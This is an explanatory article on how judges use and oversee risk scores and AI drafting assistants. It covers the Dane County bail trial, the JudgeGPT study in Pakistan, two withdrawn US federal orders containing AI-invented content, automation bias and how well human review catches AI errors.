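These results come from about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. Griffin and colleagues' final results, which cover the full two and a half years, are consistent with them. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58 per cent without it. Yet the rate of new criminal activity among all defendants was 28 per cent in the printout group and 27 per cent in the other group. Missed hearings, days in jail before trial and racial disparities did not change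 significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the null result. The PSA may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed hearings only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have made little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave differently depending on the type of bail. If that is right, even perfect use of a perfect score could not have prevented many missed hearings or new crimes, and the null result reflects the limited effect of bail as much as the commissioners' decisions.

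Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 county staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. Greiner and colleagues report that, in the meantime, the printouts were available when judges later reviewed a defendant's bail, but few chose to look at them. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, paid attention to the two risk scores and the record of past events behind them. He largely disregarded the recommendation and the violence flag, the latter because he did not know how it was calculated.

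### When does an override help?

Judges who often override a score may be correcting its errors or adding new ones. Suppose a score is wrong in 30 cases out of 100, and a judge overrides 30 of the 100 recommendations. Because the only options are release and detention, each override either fixes an error or creates one. If the judge picks the cases at random, about 9 overrides will fix errors and 21 will create them, raising the total from 30 to about 42.

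To break even, the judge has to be right in 15 of the 30 overrides. With 20 right, errors fall to 20. In general, if the score is wrong in W cases and the judge overrides it V times, of which H hit wrong advice, the number of errors left is

W − H + (V − H) = W + V − 2H.

A judge's overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them reject wrong advice, however many overrides there are. This is harder when the score is more accurate, because fewer of its recommendations are wrong. If the score were wrong in only 10% of cases, a judge who overrode it at random would reject wrong advice one time in ten, but would still need to do so more than half the time to reduce errors.

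The one-half rule weights all errors equally. A judge who thinks needless detention is twice as bad as a missed hearing can reasonably release people against the score's advice if more than a third of those overrides are right. When the same judge detains people the score recommends releasing, more than two-thirds of those overrides should be right. Dane County's commissioners mostly overrode the formula in the lenient direction, which makes sense for officials who regard needless detention as the worse error. But having the printout did not make them noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

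### Whose overrides improve on the score?

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in a 2024 paper, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. Judges often departed from the score's advice, and its influence shrank over time. Its influence should have grown if judges were learning to rely on the score instead of their own judgment.

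Stevenson and Doleac found that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict when judges would depart from the advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read as a possible sign of bias against people outside the judge's own group.

Some of these departures may have nothing to do with predicting crime. Risk scores usually count youth against an offender because young people reoffend more often, but a judge may agree with that prediction and still think a 19-year-old deserves a second chance. If researchers then count reoffending, the override looks like a mistake, though the judge knowingly accepted a higher risk to show mercy. Harsher treatment of Black defendants has no such defence. Giving judges the final say allows both kinds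 of override, so whether it makes sentencing fairer depends on the judge.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared 62 judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm and could override it. Cases went to judges at random, so the researchers could compare judges without worrying that some had easier defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that overrides were again common and that some judges did better than the algorithm.

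To find out how, Angelova and colleagues collected case-report details that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, an address in another state, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's view. They trained a model to predict each judge's decisions, with and without these details. The details improved the model's predictions for the better judges and worsened them for the weaker ones. This suggests that the better judges used the extra information consistently.

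The two groups also weighed different factors. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though these defendants were not especially likely to miss court or reoffend. A judge may assume that someone from another state will disappear, and if that person stays in jail, the judge won't find out whether the assumption was wrong.

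Sixty-two judges is a small sample for drawing conclusions about types of judge, but the finding makes a single policy on overrides for all judges look unwise. If a court discouraged all overrides, as China's FaXin system may do by reporting disagreements to a supervisor, it would lose good overrides as well as bad ones. It would be better to tell each judge how their overrides turned out, though a court could do this only for people the judge released.

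### Before-and-after studies and laboratory experiments

Most of the remaining field evidence compares courts before and after they adopted a score. A 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cover, combined 22 observational studies. On average, the odds of incarceration were 37 per cent lower with a risk tool than without one, and the odds of reoffending were 15 per cent lower. Reductions of that size would lower an incarceration rate of 40 per cent to about 30 per cent, and a reoffending rate of 30 per cent to about 27 per cent.

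These figures are much more encouraging than the results from Dane County, but Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dane County's history shows how such a bias can arise. Ten months before it introduced the PSA, the county adopted a rule that cut the median wait between booking and a first hearing from 64.5 hours to 47.7. It also began texting defendants to remind them of court dates and used citations more often in place of arrests. A researcher who compared the county before and after these changes might have found that defendants spent less time in jail and attended court more often, and credited the PSA. The randomised trial avoided this error because the reforms applied equally to the odd- and even-numbered cases it compared.

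In laboratory experiments, people also tend to use advice sparingly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw an algorithm's advice. Participants changed their prediction in 7 per cent of cases. In another experiment, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people with algorithmic advice made better predictions than people without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

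Judges might not behave like these volunteers. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many laboratory tasks have low stakes and need little expertise, and that some studies observe a single decision about whether to rely on the advice. Volunteers who see only one piece of advice can't find out whether the adviser is any good, but a judge who sees a score every day for years may learn to trust it, get bored with checking it or, as seems to have happened in Virginia, give it less and less attention.

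### An AI assistant in Pakistan

An AI assistant can help a judge with almost anything they have to read or write, whereas a risk score gives them only a number. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial of an assistant called JudgeGPT with 1,559 judges from 118 of Pakistan's district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. (*JudgeGPT* is also the title of Ferrari and colleagues' paper on other countries' courts.) The assistant runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 128,000 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes, then gives the model the question and the ten most relevant passages. The answer cites those passages in footnotes that the judge can open and check.

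The researchers assigned the judges at random to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures, with exercises in drafting, summarising and checking sources. Mehmood and colleagues report that it increased judges' use of the assistant fourfold. After 40 weeks, the average judge with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts, compared with fewer than 50 for a judge who had the same tool but only the general course.

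Trained judges also used JudgeGPT more to improve text and summarise documents, and less to answer open questions about the law, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce hallucinations. Mehmood and colleagues regard summaries and text improvement as bounded tasks that leave the judge in charge. That is fair for polishing a paragraph the judge has written, but less so for a summary, which may leave out relevant material.

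The researchers also sorted the prompts by what judges wanted the assistant to do. Nearly 60 per cent asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help putting it into words. In another fifth, the judge delegated a more substantial task, such as working out the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little guidance. If that share holds for judges with targeted training, each made such a request about once a week. Brazil forbids its judges to ask a generative tool what the decision should be, but some of these prompts seem to have done so.

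### Did JudgeGPT improve the courts' work?

Districts with a larger share of judges assigned to JudgeGPT and targeted training resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues, who made the assignments in March 2024, compared districts because the official statistics do not count cases by judge. In the median district, about 20 per cent of judges were in this group. That share was associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year than in a district with no such judges, or 6.3 per cent of the average district's total. Judges did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

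The estimate seems large for the amount of use. If the whole 6.3 per cent gain came from the 20 per cent of judges who had JudgeGPT, those judges must have resolved nearly a third more cases than usual (6.3 ÷ 0.20 = 31.5 per cent) while sending about five prompts a week. The estimate could still be right if a few prompts saved hours of drafting, or if the judges passed on what they had learned to colleagues. The true effect may also be smaller, because the researchers randomised judges, not districts, and had only one year of results after the first judges finished their training. However, districts with more of these judges looked similar beforehand to those with fewer, and the result held when the researchers left out one region at a time.

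To check whether faster work led to worse rulings, Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals and found no increase. A 20-percentage-point rise in exposure was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a drop of less than 1 per cent. The drop was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections, so the safest conclusion is that appeals stayed about the same.

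However, appeal rates are a weak measure of correctness. Whether people appeal depends on whether they can afford it, have a lawyer and notice the mistake, and on how much they stand to gain. If JudgeGPT mainly helped judges clear simple disputes that nobody would appeal anyway, the appeal rate would also fall without the judges becoming more accurate.

A rise in wrong rulings may barely change the appeal rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 1,000 rulings are wrong, and that losing parties appeal 3 per cent of wrong rulings and 1.5 per cent of right ones. That makes 16.5 appeals per 1,000 cases. If the number of wrong rulings rises to 110, ten more people suffer an injustice, but appeals rise only to 16.65. This increase of 0.15 per 1,000 cases is the same size as the decrease that Mehmood and colleagues measured.

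Better writing could hide errors if fluent judgments make people less inclined to appeal, as explanations did in the Dublin experiment. It would help to know how often higher courts overturned the rulings, since a reversal means another judge found something wrong. But appeals in Pakistan take years, so those figures do not exist yet, and they would cover only the rulings that were appealed.

Mehmood and colleagues also used a GPT model to compare the clarity, facts and legal reasoning of opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the trial began. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with targeted training, against 42 per cent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who read a sample without knowing which opinion was which agreed with the model about 71 per cent of the time, close to the 73 per cent rate at which they agreed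 with each other. So the model was probably detecting something that lawyers value, though it may also give higher ratings to prose like its own. Neither the model nor the lawyers could hear the witnesses, and a judge who believed the wrong witness can still write a clear, well-organised opinion.

### Do judges rely on AI too much or too little?

The evidence does not show that judges simply copy risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance in the studies they reviewed. In Dane County, commissioners who had the risk-score printout rejected about one recommendation in four, and in Virginia the score's influence declined over time.

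It is less clear that judges rely on scores too little. Dane County's commissioners had good reason to be cautious, because always following the formula would have led to more needless cash bail. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study, the weaker judges did rely on their algorithm too little, overriding it for poor reasons, but the judges who outperformed it would have done worse by deferring to it. The right amount of reliance depends on the score and the judge, and most judges never find out whether their overrides were right.

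We cannot safely assume that any of this applies to drafts. A commissioner who disagrees with a risk score can ignore it without extra work, because the decision takes the same few minutes either way, but a judge who disagrees with a four-page draft has to rewrite it. The judge will often have asked for the draft because time is short, whereas Dane County's commissioners got their printouts whether they wanted them or not. Drafts therefore leave more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

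Judges can also tell more easily when they disagree with a score than when they disagree with a draft. In the burglary case, a judge who thinks the man will come to court can see at once that a score of 5 out of 6 suggests he won't. A draft that is accurate but incomplete, like the summary without the hospital letter, gives no such signal.

Judges can protect themselves by deciding first and then asking for help with the wording, as they apparently did in about a fifth of the JudgeGPT prompts. But the prompts show only what judges asked for, and Pakistan's courts have no equivalent of the Wisconsin table that pairs each recommendation with the decision that followed. Researchers would need to compare the assistant's drafts with the orders judges sign to find out how often judges reject a bad draft.

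## When does a judge's review catch an AI error?

To catch an AI error, a judge needs something to compare the output with, such as the case file or a view formed beforehand. The judge also needs the time and skill to make the comparison, and the freedom to act on the result. Judges often lack at least one of these. Few studies have tested judges, so much of the evidence comes from law students, volunteers and people who monitor machines in other jobs.

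### Two orders that skipped review

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case went onto the public docket on 30 June, and Judge Henry Wingate's order in a Mississippi case brought by a teachers' federation followed on 20 July. According to the news site MeriTalk, Wingate's order named people who were not parties, misquoted a statute and cited declarations by four people unconnected to the case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* adds that the false content in the two orders included fake quotes attributed to defendants.

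Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked both judges for an explanation. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. Neals had banned such use in his chambers, but only by word of mouth. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case.

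Both judges say that every draft opinion normally goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verify. Both also say that staff published an early draft that "had not gone through the standard review process". Wingate calls this "a lapse in human oversight". Neither judge says whether he read the draft before it went out, though The Washington Times (2025) reports that both signed the final rulings. If so, the parties could not tell from the signatures whether anyone had checked the contents.

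The defendants' lawyers found the errors in both cases. Wingate's court replaced his order after three days, but Neals's opinion stood for about three weeks before the lawyers wrote to him. We can't tell whether the skipped review would have caught everything. Citation software should flag a precedent that doesn't exist, but it may not flag a declaration by someone who has no part in the lawsuit. Somebody has to compare the order with the case record to find that kind of error.

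Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. Printing is a sensible check because nobody can print a case that an AI tool has invented, but it doesn't catch false statements of fact. Neals put his ban on AI in writing. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors said courts would gain more by embracing the technology. A ban also doesn't prevent the same errors unless someone reviews the drafts, since the intern had already ignored a ban. Interim guidance from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) allows AI use but recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces.

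### Review as signal detection

A judge who reviews a draft can still miss an error or object to something correct. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose analysing both mistakes with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise.

On average, wrong AI drafts look more suspicious to a judge than sound ones, but some wrong drafts look fine and some sound ones look odd. Sensitivity is how well the judge can tell wrong drafts from sound ones. Response bias is how readily the judge objects at a given level of suspicion. Reading the whole file instead of a summary usually improves a judge's sensitivity. Worrying about delay may make a judge object less often without changing sensitivity.

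In an invented example, a court receives 1,000 AI drafts, of which 5 per cent are seriously wrong. The judges catch 60 per cent of the wrong drafts and mistakenly flag 10 per cent of the sound ones. The table compares this case with one in which a better AI system gets 1 per cent of drafts seriously wrong.

| | 5% of drafts wrong | 1% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 30 | 6 |
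| Wrong drafts that pass | 20 | 4 |
| Sound drafts flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 24% | 5.7% |

With the weaker system, 30 of the judges' 125 flags point to real errors, compared with only 6 of 105 with the better one. The judges are just as good at telling faulty drafts from sound ones as before, but the better system produces fewer errors to find and slightly more sound drafts to flag by mistake.

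Telling these judges to be more suspicious would help them catch more errors, but they would also flag many more sound drafts. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and sound drafts. To catch 80 per cent of errors without getting better at telling wrong drafts from sound ones, the judges would then have to flag about 24 per cent of sound drafts. With the weaker system, they would catch ten more errors but raise 232 false alarms instead of 95. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, they would need better information, more time or more skill.

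Real reviewers have produced similar figures. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked law students to check debt collection cases from Los Angeles. A company that has bought a debt can win such a case by default if the defendant doesn't respond and the company's papers meet certain legal requirements. Only six of the 204 reviews done without AI involved a faulty record of who had owned the debt. The students caught three of the six, and 12 per cent of their objections on this point were right. Problems with the date of the last payment were more common, appearing in 32 reviews, and 41 per cent of the students' objections about that date were right. The two checks also differ in difficulty, so rarity probably explains only part of the gap between 12 and 41 per cent.

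### Vigilance as AI improves

In the example, a judge catches about one real error in every 33 drafts with the weaker system and one in every 167 with the better system. At ten drafts a week, the time between catches grows from about three weeks to nearly four months. Over those four months, the judge also raises about 16 or 17 mistaken objections. It would be understandable if the judge began to check less.

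People who monitor for rare events get worse at detecting them as the events become rarer and the watch longer, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar behaviour among AI users, who checked less when they were short of time or confident in the tool. Some did this deliberately with unimportant work, but others did not notice at the time. One participant said that finding a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it", and a more accurate AI system would give its users fewer such reminders to check.

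Suppose the judges using the better system become reluctant to object and flag only 2 per cent of sound drafts. With the same sensitivity, they would catch about three of the ten errors and let seven pass. That is still fewer than the 20 that passed with the weaker system, and even with no review, only ten would pass. Better AI can therefore reduce a court's total errors while making its human review less useful. This assumes the remaining errors are no more serious than before. They may also be harder to spot if developers eliminate invented precedents but not subtle misreadings of evidence.

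A court could keep errors from becoming too rare by planting some, much as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. Adding 42 deliberately flawed drafts to the 1,000 from the better system would bring the error rate back to 5 per cent. The court would also learn how many errors its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from real drafts because nobody knows how many errors were missed. But the measurement would be rough. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the test would suit a whole court better than a single judge.

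Errors planted to test judges' review must never reach a real order, which is a good reason to use closed cases. But judges who know a file is a test may check it more carefully than usual. The evidence for planting errors comes from monitoring work outside the courts. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a wider choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and tests of real oversight, which take far more resources.

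### Authority to disagree

Judges nearly always have the legal power to reject an AI system's output, but they can be discouraged from using it. A judge using China's FaXin system risks a worse performance review each time they depart from its output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes agencies that require officials to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. If following the advice requires neither, a busy official has a reason to follow it that is unrelated to the case.

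Courts could remove this imbalance by requiring judges to give reasons for following advice as well as for overriding it. In the burglary case, the judge would have to write why the missed hearing justified detention, and might look in the file for an explanation and find the hospital letter. The evidence for this measure is thin. Green lists written justification for overrides among the practices that researchers still needed to evaluate, and a rule that covers both choices goes further. A judge could also have an AI assistant write the reasons. This would be less likely to work if the court required the judge to name a relevant document that the AI system had not mentioned, or to confirm that there was none.

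Judges' authority to override the AI also needs limits, because some overrides are unfair. Green cites studies in which judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An audit of many overrides can reveal this pattern.

Counting overrides is a poor way to test whether a judge is really reviewing an AI's drafts. Green describes guidance from European and British data protection bodies under which a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. But if only 1 per cent of drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer will agree with 99 per cent of them. Requiring more disagreement than that would push the reviewer to reject good drafts.

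A more informative test is to have other people review a random sample of approved cases from scratch. Worledge and colleagues did this with 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted, with at least three trained law students reviewing each case. Four per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to require rejection, but the court had rejected none. The audit shows that a second review can find mistakes that routine approval missed, but it does not measure how well the court catches AI errors, because the court had reviewed these cases without the researchers' AI tool.

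### Information beyond the AI's output

Judges may know things about a case that a risk tool does not, but they lose much of this advantage when the AI system also selects what they read. A judge who has only the system's summary can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is complete or true.

Policymakers often propose that AI systems explain their output. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use algorithmic predictions better, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound reasonable without giving the reader any way to test it.

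Worledge and colleagues therefore built the Default Assistant, a tool that assesses whether each legal requirement is met and quotes the relevant passage as evidence, with a link to its page. The software finds the quotations in the original documents before it writes its explanation. They tested it with 66 law students, who reviewed cases either with or without the tool.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than students working alone, and took about a quarter less time. They caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, while students working alone caught 11. Of the 11 cases with defects that should have stopped the judgment, students with the assistant caught 9 and those working alone caught 8.

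The students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the tool had judged correctly. This is the most harmful form of automation bias, because the AI caused errors that would not otherwise have happened. The benefits of correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

Citations are less useful for catching omissions, because a judge can click on a quotation to check it but has no link to a document that the AI left out. The Default Assistant checks each requirement using the four or ten pages that seem most relevant, from files that average about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues found that it rarely missed relevant pages during development, but a debt file is much more predictable than the evidence in a custody case. A summary tool could list every document it did not cite, so the judge in the burglary case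 would at least see that the file contained a letter from a hospital.

### Time

Lawyers at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each default judgment request and have to verify more than a dozen requirements in that time. Worledge and colleagues' trained annotators took 14.1 minutes for the same kind of case. In the experiment, students had up to ten minutes, and those without AI rejected 8 of the 11 cases with the most serious defects. The court's record of none out of six looks much worse, but besides more time, the students had an explicit checklist, a recent training session and no backlog.

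Lawyers found the errors in Neals's and Wingate's orders. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only about 6 per cent of debt collection cases, so most of these cases have no defence lawyer to look for errors, and any that the court misses are likely to stand.

Research on appeal judges also suggests that workload affects scrutiny. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) studied a surge of cases from one federal agency that raised the caseload of two American appeals courts by more than 40 per cent. The courts began to reverse lower courts less often in ordinary civil appeals. Because these appeals were separate from the cases that had surged, a change in the mix of cases is less likely to explain the result. The drop in reversals doesn't prove that the judges missed more errors, since some of the earlier reversals may have been unnecessary.

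A caseload limit would be expensive, though perhaps less so than it sounds. The Los Angeles court, the largest trial court in the United States, sends as many as 30,000 debt collection requests a year to staff for manual review. Reviewing 30,000 requests takes 2,000 hours at four minutes each and would take 7,050 hours at 14.1 minutes each. The extra 5,050 hours are roughly the annual work of three full-time lawyers.

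AI could free up some of that time, but courts usually adopt it to deal with more cases. If an assistant saves a judge ten minutes on a draft and the court then assigns another case, the judge has no more time for review than before. Requiring a minimum review time would not be enough either, because a judge can leave a document open without reading it. *Looks Fine to Me* concludes that the amount of interaction with an AI tool is not, by itself, evidence of effective oversight.

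### Competence

A reviewer needs to know the law, the case and the mistakes a particular tool tends to make. AI can gradually weaken a reviewer's knowledge of the law. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automating routine work leaves people to watch for the unexpected while eroding the skills they need to do so. A law clerk who has never written a bail ruling from scratch may not notice that a draft lacks an important step. Courts could address this by having clerks regularly draft without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

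Mehmood and colleagues found that training judges in Pakistan to use a specific AI tool shifted their use of it towards tasks whose results are easier to verify. Their trial did not measure whether trained judges caught more of the tool's errors. The study by Worledge and colleagues can't show whether training helps people catch errors either, because students with and without the Default Assistant had the same 80-minute training.

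In older research, Green reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, attribute the bias to technical, psychological and social causes that can interact. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help users stay aware of the bias, but a judge who is aware of it may still have only four minutes for a case. Training probably helps most when it teaches reviewers where to look. For example, a course could show judges real drafts with invented quotations, let them search for the errors and then tell them which ones they missed.

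### A view formed before the advice

A judge who sees the AI's answer first may review it badly, even with enough time and a complete file. Automation bias leads people to check too little. They may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Anchoring can affect even a judge who checks carefully. If a draft proposes a sentence of eight years, a judge may study every page and reduce the sentence to seven, but might have chosen five without the draft.

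A Thomson Reuters article describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and other biases influenced decisions in ways that could produce errors. In later research, irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. The article also mentions some evidence that judges can compensate for a bias if they know about it and want to correct it.

Advice can also change how judges view the other facts. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* reports an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced a defendant in a short written case. The researchers varied only whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge received risk information. The same risk information made judges less likely to jail the affluent defendant and more likely to jail the poor one. Checking the score's accuracy would not have revealed this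 effect, because it came from how judges combined the score with the defendant's circumstances.

Judges could guard against AI errors by recording a provisional decision before they see the AI's advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order in two experiments in which participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support reduced participants' accuracy more when they received it before making their own judgment. Green also cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making an initial decision. None of these results shows how well the method would work for judges deciding real cases.

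Bail courts could easily try having judges record a decision before they see the score. A judge would write "release, with weekly reporting", look at the score, and then keep or change the decision. The court would record all three steps so that an audit could examine which changes helped. However, judges might become attached to their first view and ignore good advice, which would be a loss where the judge predicts poorly and the score is reasonably accurate.

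The method is harder to apply to drafts. To form an independent view of a long case, the judge has to read the file before opening the draft, so the AI saves time only on writing. A court that adopted the tool to save reading time may not accept that. For a routine application, the judge could note just the likely outcome and the two or three facts that matter most.

### Why drafts are harder to review than scores

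A draft judgment may contain dozens of claims, whereas a risk score is only one. Suppose a draft contains 60 factual statements, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. About 6 per cent of such drafts will contain at least one error. If a draft contains one error, a judge who checks ten of the 60 statements at random has a one-in-six chance of finding it. The judge could improve these odds by checking the statements that matter most to the outcome, but would first need to know which ones those are.

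A confused paragraph from a tired clerk also gives the judge a reason to look more closely, but an AI assistant can describe a precedent that does not exist as smoothly as one that does. The lawyer Tom Martin argues in *The AI Law Professor* (2026) that an AI draft is an unusually strong anchor because it looks exactly like something a lawyer would write. This opinion is plausible, but he is addressing lawyers and does not test it on judges.

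Experiments on judges, including the studies of anchoring and risk information, have mostly used numbers or short items of advice. The evidence on longer texts comes from people who are not judges. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text reduced the time the students needed by 30 per cent without a measured drop in quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This fits the results from Los Angeles, where the assistant also directed students to the original documents.

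It is hard to say whether judges would do better or worse than these students. Judges have read many well-written briefs that turned out to be wrong, so they may be less easily impressed by polished writing. But they also have more cases and less time. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that participants in many laboratory studies make only predictions, not decisions.

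### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. The first is that they rely on people to correct algorithms, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. The second is that they make faulty systems seem safe enough to use, while shifting the blame for errors onto the people who operate them.

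In support of the first claim, Green cites research on London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged three times as many of its matches correct as actually were. He also sees a basic problem in the reviewer's task. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than officials, then ask the same officials to judge when the predictions are wrong, which can be harder than making a prediction.

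State v. Loomis illustrates Green's second claim. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing if they received written warnings about the tool's limitations and kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it must be good enough to justify those changes. He thinks the court should have examined the tool's quality more closely instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

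Green gives an example of misplaced blame from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In the milder case of the withdrawn court orders, both judges traced the errors to a junior member of staff. Grassley objected in a speech published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, saying that a lawyer could not excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. Both judges did, however, accept that they were responsible for the accuracy of their orders.

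People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively, despite claims that they can't. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reviews criticism of human oversight and finds mixed results, with some benefits from human involvement. Green himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In Dane County's bail trial, always following the formula would have led to more needless cash bail than leaving the decision to commissioners.

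A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can also improve on its results if the two make different mistakes. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, the AI assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven legal requirements, yet students working with it did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of them. These differences were not statistically significant, but they are some evidence that a less accurate person doesn't always make the result worse.

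Green's criticism of the policies is better supported. The Los Angeles court's four-minute review failed on the same kind of debt case that students mostly managed with ten minutes and a checklist. A rule that only requires a human to review each case would treat both procedures as equally safe. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly distinguishes meaningful oversight, which depends on the reviewer's power and position, from effective oversight, which leads to better outcomes. A court's oversight can be meaningful in this sense and still not catch errors.

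Later researchers have kept human oversight but set a higher standard for it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They propose that some people check individual outputs while others look for patterns over days or weeks and enforce the rules. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

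This is closer to Green's position than it may seem, since his criticism concerns people who judge individual outputs. He does not want to remove them and let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it should have to show that the tool is suitable and that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the evidence and decide whether to approve the system. For a court that wants an AI assistant, this evidence could include the share of planted errors its judges caught under their normal workload.

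## What does the law require of the human in the loop?

Most rules on AI in courts require a judge to make the decision and answer for it, but few require the judge to review the AI's work well. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as they received a list of warnings and had other reasons for the sentence. The European Union will go further from December 2027, when its rules on human oversight begin to cover many judicial tools. Even those rules set no minimum share of errors that a judge must catch.

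Some rules require only that a person make or sign the decision. Others also make that person responsible for it. A stricter rule would set a standard for the review, for instance that the reviewer must have read the file and be free to reject the AI's output. A judge who signs an AI draft without reading it satisfies the first kind of rule and may have to answer for any mistakes, but has not reviewed the draft.

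### A risk score with warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. They dropped the related charges under an agreement that let the judge consider them at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

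The sentencing judge received a background report that included COMPAS scores. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). The report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. In ruling out probation, the judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and told him he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

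Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, which guarantees fair legal procedure. Northpointe (now Equivant) treated the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret, so he couldn't test the score's accuracy. He also objected that the score described a group of offenders rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

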